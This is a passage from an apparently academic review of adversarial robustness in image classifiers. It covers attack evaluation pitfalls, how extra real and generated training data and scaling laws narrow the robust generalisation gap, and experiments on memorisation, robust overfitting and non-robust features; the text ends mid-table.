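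Newer attacks keep lowering measured robust accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several cases. Guo and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Kassis and colleagues showed that purification with diffusion models, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness often enough.

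Talluri also built a tool, Auto-ART, that checks for masking before running attacks that need a lot of compute. It detected 11 of 12 known cases (92%). This is weak evidence, because Talluri chose the threshold for the main warning signal to reach that rate on known cases.

The signal itself is also questionable. It is the average length of the loss gradient, and a value above 0.1 counts as a warning. A network with vanishing gradients would score near zero and not be flagged, though Auto-ART has two other signals that might catch it. Among ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the main signal flagged two, including one trained with a fast adversarial training method by Wong and colleagues. That flag looks like a false alarm, because in Croce and Hein's tests AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy by only 2.9 points from the reported figure, and gradient attacks did much better than Square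 Attack, the opposite of what gradient masking usually produces.

In Auto-ART's other experiment, Talluri attacked the ten models, all from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, with several kinds of perturbation. Accuracy averaged over the kinds was 12.3 points below ℓ∞ accuracy, and accuracy under the most damaging kind was 23.5 points below. (The abstract gives 23.5 as the difference between average and worst, but that difference is 11.2.) The exact figures depend on the radius chosen for each norm, and no natural rule makes an ℓ1 radius equivalent to an ℓ∞ one. The results still show that a standard-to-robust gap measured with one norm isn't a measure of robustness in general.

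### Checkpoints and mismatched attacks

Choosing the checkpoint on the test set can also distort a gap, though only by about 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' comparison. The effect is probably small because all checkpoints are scored on the same test images, so an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together.

The strength of the attack can matter far more. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of one of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 58% to 53.42%. Results also differ between the best checkpoint and the last because of robust overfitting, so two papers can report quite different gaps for the same training run without either making a mistake.

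The robust generalisation gap has a further problem, because it depends on two attacked accuracies. Suppose the attack overestimates training accuracy by a points and test accuracy by b points. Then

measured gap = true gap + a − b

If researchers use the same attack on both sets, the two errors partly cancel. But adversarial training already produces attacked training images, usually with only a few PGD steps, and researchers may reuse the accuracy on those images while testing with a stronger attack. This makes b smaller than a and the gap too large. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about four points of test accuracy when the attack went from seven steps to twenty. If training accuracy would drop by a similar amount, using seven steps for training accuracy and twenty for test accuracy would add about four points to the gap.

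In catastrophic overfitting, the extreme case, the network isn't robust to PGD even on its training images. Comparing its training accuracy under the one-step attack with its test accuracy under PGD would wrongly suggest a huge failure to generalise.

### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

Attacks look for the worst perturbation in the set. A different question is how often a perturbation drawn at random would cause an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network still answers correctly:

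PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random from the perturbation set

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures on 229 models. The table shows some of its results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The attack is 20-step PGD, and the noise changes each value by a random amount of up to 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Standard test accuracy | Test accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under noise, correctly classified test images only | Train-test gap under PGD (points) | Train-test gap under noise (points) |
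|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 99.6% | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 53.2% | 99.6% | 16.1 | 10.3 |

The noise accuracies leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise. The gaps under noise apparently include them, since a network with 99.6% test accuracy couldn't otherwise have a gap of 11.4 points.

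For the PGD-trained network, the train-test gap under noise is less than half the gap under attack. Across the six adversarial training methods in the benchmark, the gap under noise is 39% to 64% of the gap under attack. Most of the gap under noise is probably the ordinary gap on unperturbed images, because noise causes few additional errors.

The standard-to-robust gap shrinks much more. Measured over all test images, noise lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about 0.3 points, while the attack lowers it by 34 points. For the normally trained network, the drops are about 2 and 95 points.

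Of the test images that the normally trained network classified correctly, 89.8% stayed correct in at least 99% of random draws, but PGD found a failure for essentially all of them. The failures must therefore be rare within the perturbation set but present around almost every image. Random draws can't measure how rare the failures are once they are too rare to appear in the sample.

Training on random noise doesn't remove these failures either. It raised accuracy under noise to 99.1% but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. A related method that concentrates on the most harmful random draws had 33.5% accuracy against 20-step PGD, but zero against AutoAttack and against another attack with a different loss. Testing it only with PGD would therefore have overstated its robustness.

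### What to report with a gap

Two reported gaps are comparable only if their authors state:

- the attack, and whether they used the same one on training and test images;
- the norm and radius of the perturbation set;
- the number and size of the steps, and the number of restarts;
- the checkpoint rule: last epoch, best on the test set or best on a validation set;
- the data: which images they used for training and testing, any extra training data, and whether the accuracy leaves out images that the network already got wrong.

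## Experiments that change the amount of training data

A strong attack and a consistent rule for choosing checkpoints give a more accurate estimate of the gap on CIFAR-10, but the gap remains. One possible cause is that the 50,000 training images are enough to learn an accurate classifier but too few to learn a robust one. If so, removing training images should reduce robust accuracy more than standard accuracy, and adding images should shrink the gap.

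### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues drew nested random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with equal numbers of images per class. They trained networks on each subset, some normally and some adversarially against PGD, and attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD at several radii. For each subset size and radius, they kept the best accuracy that any network reached, because they were interested in the effect of the data rather than of one training recipe.

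On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. SVHN is the most informative because it has over 600,000 training images, enough for both kinds of accuracy to level off. Accuracy without an attack reached its maximum with far fewer images than accuracy under attack did.

The number of training images needed for robustness also depends on the network. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed one that thresholds pixel values. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust, because it no longer had to learn the thresholding from examples. The same layer made no real difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours don't cluster around two values.

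These results fit the paper's proof that, in a simplified statistical model, robust learning needs more data. But they can't show what would happen on CIFAR-10 with more than 50,000 training images.

### Half a million more photographs

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 more training images from that collection. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else, then used its scores to pick 50,000 new images per CIFAR-10 class, leaving out any that were close to a CIFAR-10 test image. A normally trained network gave the new images labels, known as pseudo-labels. They then trained a robust network with TRADES on the old and new images together.

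A network trained adversarially with extra images had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest PGD attack found in the study, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Normal training with the same extra images produced a network with 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the images helped against attacks only in combination with adversarial training.

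True labels for additional training images made little difference. SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. Both sets are labelled, so pseudo-labels could be compared directly with true labels. At ε = 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gave 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels gave 86.4%. Robustness mostly requires a network's predictions to stay stable around each image, and unlabelled images can help with that.

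The extra SVHN images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points and standard accuracy by 2.4, from 94.7% to 97.1%. They removed about 43% of the errors under attack and 45% of those without one, so the relative benefit was about the same. Robust accuracy rose by more points because there were many more errors to remove under attack, so the larger rise is not strong evidence that robustness has a special need for data.

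*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) made a more controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, training the same networks with and without the 500,000 extra images and testing them with AutoAttack plus one further attack. Adding the images raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 63.05% for a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, and from 57.17% to 65.88% for a larger one. It also eliminated robust overfitting, which suggests that such overfitting is largely due to having too few images.

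Returns diminish quickly, however. Carmon and colleagues got about half their improvement from the first 100,000 images, although they warn that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to judge.

### Images from a generator trained on the same data

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a million pictures generated by a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. A normally trained classifier labelled the new pictures. Adversarial training on the original and generated images raised the larger network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, and to 66.10% with 100 million generated images and longer training.

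Generated images help even though the generator has no information about cats or trucks beyond what is in the original images. Adversarial training on 50,000 images shows the network the same ones hundreds of times, and a generator can replace most of those repeats with plausible new images. Gowal and colleagues checked how new the images were by finding each one's nearest neighbour in a space of image features. For mixup's blended images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For the diffusion model's images, it was a training image 29% of the time, a test image 29% of the time, and otherwise another generated image. The diffusion model's images were therefore no closer to the training set than to the test set.

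Generated images can improve robustness even when they are poor. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from it. Adding these raised the smaller network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small, given that the baseline varied by about 0.4 points between training runs, but it fits their theoretical argument. If a network has unlimited capacity, the generator only has to produce every kind of realistic image some of the time, as long as realistic images are labelled correctly and the generator doesn't happen to produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. If capacity is limited, fitting unrealistic images leaves less of it for realistic ones, so the generator's output has to resemble the real distribution closely.

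*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of image quality by switching to a newer diffusion model. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero means the statistics match. The new model lowered the FID from 3.28 to 1.82. People can't see the difference between the two models' images, but robust accuracy rose from 66.11% to 70.69%, with half as many generated images.

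The table lists these additions in order. "Smaller" and "larger" refer to the two wide residual networks above, and all rows use CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Source | Images added | Network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | Smaller | 55.4% (published TRADES network) | 62.5% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | The same 500,000 | Smaller | 54.44% | 63.05% |
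| Rebuffi and colleagues | The same 500,000 | Larger | 57.17% | 65.88% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million generated | Smaller | 54.44% | 60.73% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million generated | Larger | 57.14% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | Larger | 57.14% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million from a better generator | Larger | 66.11% (older generator) | 70.69% |

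A million generated images helped less than half a million real ones, at least with the 2021 generator. Altering the existing training images can also help. Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup were no better than early stopping, but Rebuffi and colleagues got more out of such methods by testing with a running average of the network's weights instead of the final weights. With this averaging, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, raised the larger network's robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07% without new data.

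### How many images are enough

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller network with different numbers of generated images, always for 400 epochs. The table shows its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
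| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | none |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | none |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | none |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

Robust overfitting decreased as generated images were added and was gone by 500,000, ten times the size of the original training set. Without generated images, the robust generalisation gap was nearly 60 points at the end of training. Adding them narrowed the gap by lowering robust accuracy on the training set and raising it on the test set.

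Robust test accuracy barely improves after the first million generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training must also matter. Each epoch used 50,000 images regardless of how many were available, so a run of 400 epochs drew only about 15 million generated images, and most of a collection of 50 million would have gone unused.

With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. With no generated images, increasing it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The harm Rice and colleagues found from long training therefore seems to come from repeating the same images rather than from the number of updates.

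### A scaling law for robustness

If more images, larger networks and better generators all help, a natural question is how far they could go together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to answer it for CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. They then fitted a formula to the loss on the test set, which combined the loss on unperturbed images with the effect of a 40-step PGD attack. Slightly rearranged, it is

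L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and γ = 0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the middle term shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor that scaling cannot get below. Poorer images raise this floor and, because ζ is negative, also reduce the gain from adding more images.

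For a network with 316 million parameters, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, and the total loss is 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a linear equation, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives 71% under PGD. According to the formula, doubling the number of images would add about 1.2 points, doubling the size of the network about 0.7, and using a perfect generator, with an FID of zero, about 3.5.

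The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget between network size and training data. With high-quality images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training data. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' network. With a larger budget, a network of 366 million parameters reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and a standard accuracy of 93.68%.

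The same formula predicts a ceiling of about 90% accuracy, because only E = 0.48 remains with an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images. With images of the best quality in the study, the ceiling would be about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect images. That is nearly a billion times as many as their record run used (a little over 10²¹), and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

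The rate of improvement is better supported than the ceiling. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets of images that the researchers had left out of the fit, and it helped them find better networks. Estimating the ceiling requires extending both the formula and the straight line that converts loss to accuracy far beyond the range of their experiments. A second formula that also fitted the data well has a loss floor of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87% under the same conversion. The 10³⁰ figure is based on the training methods and network type of 2024, so a more efficient method could greatly reduce it.

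### Errors that memorisation can't explain

Most of these training runs used nearly every generated image only once. This rules out memorisation as an explanation of the remaining errors, because memorising an image lowers the training loss only if the image is used again. When each image appears only once, the training loss measures how well the network performs on images it has not yet been trained on.

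Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained one network on 300 million generated images and no original CIFAR-10 images. Its test accuracy was 93.27% without an attack and 71.7% under AutoAttack. Memorising training images can't be the main reason it failed on the remaining 28.3%.

The record network is a less clean example. It made between one and a half and two passes through its generated images, and one in eight of its training images came from CIFAR-10, so it trained on each original image more than a thousand times. Its robust accuracy was still only two points higher.

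Overfitting could also enter through the generator, which learned repeatedly from the same 50,000 images. It may have copied some of them, and it can't generate a kind of cat that none of them shows. By a rough estimate from the formula's quality term, replacing the best generator with a perfect one would raise the ceiling by about six points, which would explain part of the remaining error but not most of it. Based on the other two terms, the network may also need more images or more parameters.

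### Perturbed images that people also misread

Some of the remaining errors may be on perturbed images that no longer match their labels, and robust accuracy is not a fair measure on such images. Bartoldson and colleagues checked for this in the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team classified the perturbed images and then the originals, and said how confident they were. GPT-4 also classified the perturbed images.

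The researchers called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The perturbation had, for example, given another animal the features of a bird or a deer. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

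Such perturbations arise because a highly robust network ignores most changes that look like faint noise to a person, which forces the attack to alter features that people use too. Even a radius of 8/255 can be enough to change what such a small picture seems to show.

On average, the three participants gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed images. The researchers assumed that the participants would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, and so estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, and they suggest that invalid images explain both figures.

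The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The participants didn't see the 7,371 other images and would probably have misclassified some of them, which would lower the estimate. They also misclassified 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images even without a perturbation, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and sometimes hard to recognise, so the attack caused only about two thirds of their errors. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often, so 90.46% doesn't measure how robust human vision is.

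Three participants from one laboratory are too few to establish the exact number of invalid images, but the finding that there are hundreds is convincing because anyone can look at the examples. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network is therefore still about 17 points less accurate than people on images that people can recognise.

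### Larger photographs and newer uses of diffusion models

Generated images have helped much less on ImageNet. When Gowal and colleagues added them to the training of a 152-layer residual network, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%, and standard accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet already has over a million training images, so the generated ones added proportionally far less than on CIFAR-10, and realistic images of that size were harder to generate in 2021. A million training images aren't enough to close the robust generalisation gap, which Luo and colleagues measured at up to 19.7 points on ImageNet in 2026.

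In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use the diffusion model's internal features as well as the images it generates. The model's inner layers compute these features, which represent what an image shows, as it removes noise from the image. They add a term to the adversarial training loss that encourages the classifier's features for a perturbed image to match the diffusion model's features for that image. The term applies only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without it.

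A linear classifier using only the diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than a normally trained network, but it needed adversarial training to compete at the usual perturbation radii. Combined with adversarial training and generated images, the features raised standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments used 4 million generated images and networks that had already learned general visual features from other data.

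The improvement added to the gain from generated images, even with 50 million of them on CIFAR-10. The generator had therefore learned something useful that the classifier didn't learn from the generated images alone. This suggests that performance is limited by what a network learns from each image as well as by the number of images.

### How much of the gap extra data has closed

Mądry and colleagues' network withstood attacks on essentially all of its training images but only 44.0% of test images under AutoAttack, a gap of about 56 points. The results above show roughly how that gap has changed since.

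| Part of the original gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Closed by better training and a larger network, with no added images | 13.1 |
| Closed by 50 million generated images and longer training | 13.5 |
| Closed by a still larger network and more generated images | 3.0 |
| Remaining: perturbed images that the human study judged invalid | 7.3 |
| Remaining: valid perturbed images that the best network misclassifies | 19.0 |

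The split is approximate because the changes interact. A larger network gains more from extra images, and longer training helps only when there are enough images. Still, extra data has closed roughly 25% to 30% of the original gap, which is a little over half of the progress so far.

Extra data has narrowed the robust generalisation gap more than the standard-to-robust gap. A network that sees each generated image once has almost no robust generalisation gap between the images it trains on and new ones from the same generator. This is partly because it no longer fits its training images perfectly under attack, and its robust test accuracy is still only about 72%. The standard-to-robust gap was 41.5 points for the adversarially trained network in Raghunathan and colleagues' table, and it is still 20 points for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, after training on 500 million images.

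## Experiments on what causes the gap

Extra data narrows the gap on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't show what goes wrong when a network is trained on too little data. Researchers have attributed the gap to memorisation, unsuitable labels, a minority of harmful training images, fragile features, sharp minima, and perturbations that keep changing during training. Some of their experiments intervene on the suspected cause and measure how the gap changes. Others find only a correlation, which could also arise if the suspected cause is a side effect of poor generalisation.

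Many of these experiments are about robust overfitting, which accounts for only a minority of the errors under attack.

### Memorising random labels

Earlier work had shown that normal training can memorise random labels, but nobody knew whether adversarial training could. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and training a wide residual network against ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. Because no rule connects random labels to the images, a network can fit them only by memorising each image together with the perturbation set around it.

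Plain PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust training accuracy with true labels. TRADES also did so with random labels, but PGD training failed to fit them at all, whatever the network, optimiser, perturbation radius or number of attack steps.

The difference lies in the loss, because TRADES also trains on unperturbed images. During the first 25 epochs on random labels, its accuracy rose on unperturbed images but not on perturbed ones, so the network memorised the images first and made the answers robust afterwards. PGD training uses only the loss on perturbed images, and its gradient can change abruptly. Write L for the loss on an unperturbed image, J for the highest loss in its perturbation set, and θ₁ and θ₂ for two settings of the weights. Dong and colleagues prove that

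‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and K limits how fast the gradient of L changes as the input changes. When θ₁ and θ₂ are almost equal, the first term on the right nearly vanishes but 2εK remains, because a tiny change in the weights can make a quite different perturbation the worst one. This is only an upper limit, but the measured gradients of PGD training did jump in this way. An intervention then supported the explanation. When training began with the loss on unperturbed images and shifted gradually to the perturbed ones, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

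A network of this size therefore has enough capacity to memorise 50,000 images under attack, so perfect robust training accuracy is not evidence that it has learned a general rule. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation had little effect on TRADES's ability to memorise. These results don't prove that networks memorise when the labels are true. In a closer test, which randomised only some of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, until training failed.

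### Labels that demand too much confidence

Dong and colleagues argue that a correct label can become unsuitable once an adversary perturbs the image. They don't claim that many CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. The usual training label assigns a probability of 1 to one class everywhere in the perturbation set. If a photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, its worst-case perturbed version may look even more like one, but the label still assigns a probability of 1 to "cat", and the network can fit that label only by memorising the image.

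Consistent with this explanation, robust overfitting doesn't occur when ε is small, and the same images are hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues ranked all the training images by their loss under attack on each of two networks trained from different random seeds. Kendall's rank coefficient, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.85, so about 92% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Difficulty is therefore a property of the data, but an image can be hard without having an unsuitable label.

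Their intervention was temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average p of the network's predictions for each training image and adds the penalty w‖f(x′) − p‖² to the loss on the perturbed image x′. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden rise in confidence. The table gives the robust test accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

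| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| With co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount, helped much less than temporal ensembling, whose targets depend on the image. We would expect this difference if only some labels were unsuitable. But temporal ensembling also makes the whole training set harder to fit, so its success doesn't establish whether unsuitable labels caused the gap.

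Random label errors can improve robustness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, used label noise to reduce overfitting. Robust test error at the end of training fell from 62.8% to 56.2%, while robust training error rose from 10.7% to 30.0%. This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues' result with partly random labels, but the noise probably works differently in the two cases. A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same, but not one that changes from epoch to epoch, as labels presumably do when noise serves as a regulariser.

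### Removing the harmful training images

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether certain images cause robust overfitting by removing images from CIFAR-10 according to their loss under attack. Removing small-loss images from the beginning of training prevented robust overfitting, but removing large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before it normally starts, didn't.

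Dong and colleagues blame hard images, which have a large loss, while Yu and colleagues blame images with a small loss. Tian and Mao (2023) point out in *On robust overfitting* that these explanations appear to conflict. This may be partly because of when the loss is measured. Yu and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. Those images had a larger loss before the cut, so they could be hard images that the network has since memorised.

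That doesn't explain why removing large-loss images failed. One possible reason is that it also left fewer training images, which makes robust overfitting worse and could have hidden a benefit. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other and usually keep those with a small loss, did remove most of the fall in robust test accuracy in Dong and colleagues' comparison. The evidence that hard images don't cause robust overfitting is therefore weaker than it looks.

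Removing small-loss images has a different problem, which appears when the trained network is tested against a stronger attack. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes over-memorisation, in which a network suddenly assigns high confidence to many training images soon after the learning-rate cut, and continues to do so even if those images are removed from training. In normal training on CIFAR-10, removing these images reduced the train-test gap from 4.84 to 4.42 points, whereas removing images that had been easy all along increased it to 5.57.

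In adversarial training, dropping images that the network already classified confidently made it less robust in a way that PGD couldn't detect. Final accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.16% to 52.52%, as it might if robust overfitting had been cured, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.70% to 32.90%. The threshold may be part of the reason. Lin and colleagues dropped every image whose unperturbed loss was below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability above 22% for the correct class. That is not high confidence, so the rule stops training on an image almost as soon as the network begins to recognise it.

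Altering the confident images worked better than removing them. Lin and colleagues applied a standard set of random image changes to them repeatedly. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.62%, compared with 44.27% when the same kind of changes were used in the ordinary way. In single-step training, where catastrophic overfitting had reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to zero, the method raised it to 42.53%. The experiments with altered images support Lin and colleagues' argument that excessive memorisation causes all these kinds of overfitting, but the removal experiment is poor evidence for it.

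In 2026 Lee and Chung avoided shrinking the training set by replacing images instead of removing them. They started with CIFAR-10 images that all of their 18-layer networks had classified correctly at peak robust accuracy, and swapped up to 20% of them for images that those networks had all misclassified. As they swapped more images, robust test accuracy deteriorated further under PGD training and the gap widened. This is some of the best evidence that particular images drive robust overfitting.

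It doesn't explain why those images are hard. Lee and Chung argue that the images contain robust features that a small network can't represent, since larger networks get far fewer images wrong at their peak. But larger networks may also have memorised more of their training images by that point, and counting correct answers doesn't distinguish memorising from learning.

### Robust teachers that make students worse

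Lee and Chung also kept the hard images but replaced their labels with a teacher network's probabilities, then trained student networks on them (adversarial distillation). Across many published models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

The teacher's uncertainty on the hard images, measured by entropy, was a better predictor. Entropy is zero when a teacher gives one class a probability of 1, and about 2.30 when it gives ten classes equal probabilities. The table compares two teachers, with results averaged over five distillation methods.

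| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on hard training images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's standard test accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's test accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's robust generalisation gap (points) | 53.20 | 28.13 |
| Student's fall from its best checkpoint (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The confident teacher was Gowal and colleagues' highly robust network, trained with 100 million generated images. Its students did no better than networks trained on ordinary labels, probably because its confident predictions were nearly the same as those labels. With an uncertain teacher, the students' robust test accuracy remained stable even when 20% of the training images were hard, and their robust training accuracy stayed below 100%.

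These results fit Dong and colleagues' view that excessive certainty forces a network to memorise. However, the two teachers differ in design and training data as well as in confidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence. A teacher with low confidence on hard images may also be less confident on easy ones. A cleaner test would use a single teacher and soften its predictions only on the hard images.

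### Useful features that an adversary can reverse

Memorisation concerns patterns that hold only for individual training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks are also vulnerable because of patterns that do hold for new images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

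E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, so normal training uses it, but an adversary can reverse it.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on them still classified 63.3% of the unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, the new label depended on the true class in a fixed way, so the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label, and accuracy was still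 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the classes, and overfitting the training images isn't the only reason normal networks are vulnerable.

For the opposite experiment, they built a training set limited to the features that a robust network uses. Let g(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they took another, randomly chosen image and altered it by gradient descent to minimise

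‖ g(xᵣ) − g(x) ‖₂

where xᵣ is the altered image, which then received the label of x. To the robust network, xᵣ looks like x. Any features that g ignores should come mostly from the random starting image and tell a new network nothing about the label.

Normal training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When Ilyas and colleagues used a normally trained network for g instead, a network trained on the resulting images had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness. Changing only the training data can therefore make a network much more robust, which is strong evidence that non-robust features cause much of the standard-to-robust gap in normal training.

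The network's robustness still didn't carry over fully to new images. Its accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations with ε = 0.25 was:

| Images under attack | Robust accuracy | Drop from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 77.33% | |
| Test images altered in the same way | 62.49% | 14.84 |
| Ordinary test images | 48.27% | 14.22 |

The first drop is an ordinary generalisation gap, because the altered training and test images come from the same distribution. The second drop comes from a change of distribution. About half of the 29-point difference is therefore due to learning from a finite sample, and the other half to distribution shift.

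These proportions don't apply to the 54-point gap of ordinary adversarial training, where training and test images come from the same distribution before the attack, so there is no shift like the one from altered to ordinary images. The experiment with altered images also used a small radius and a network that was never trained against an attack. The 14.84 points are more useful, because they show that a sizeable gap remains even when the training images contain mainly robust features.

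Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist, and cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed without exploiting non-robust features.

### Flat and sharp minima

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. As a function of the weights, the loss on test images is a slightly shifted version of the loss on training images, so the loss should rise less from training to test images if the network is at a flat minimum.

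Wu, Xia and Wang turned this idea into a training method in 2020. Adversarial weight perturbation changes the network's weights, as well as its inputs, in the direction that raises the loss, and so pushes training towards flatter minima. Stutz and colleagues compared it with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust error with AutoAttack:

| Method | Robust training error, end | Robust test error, end | Robust test error, early stopping |
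|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
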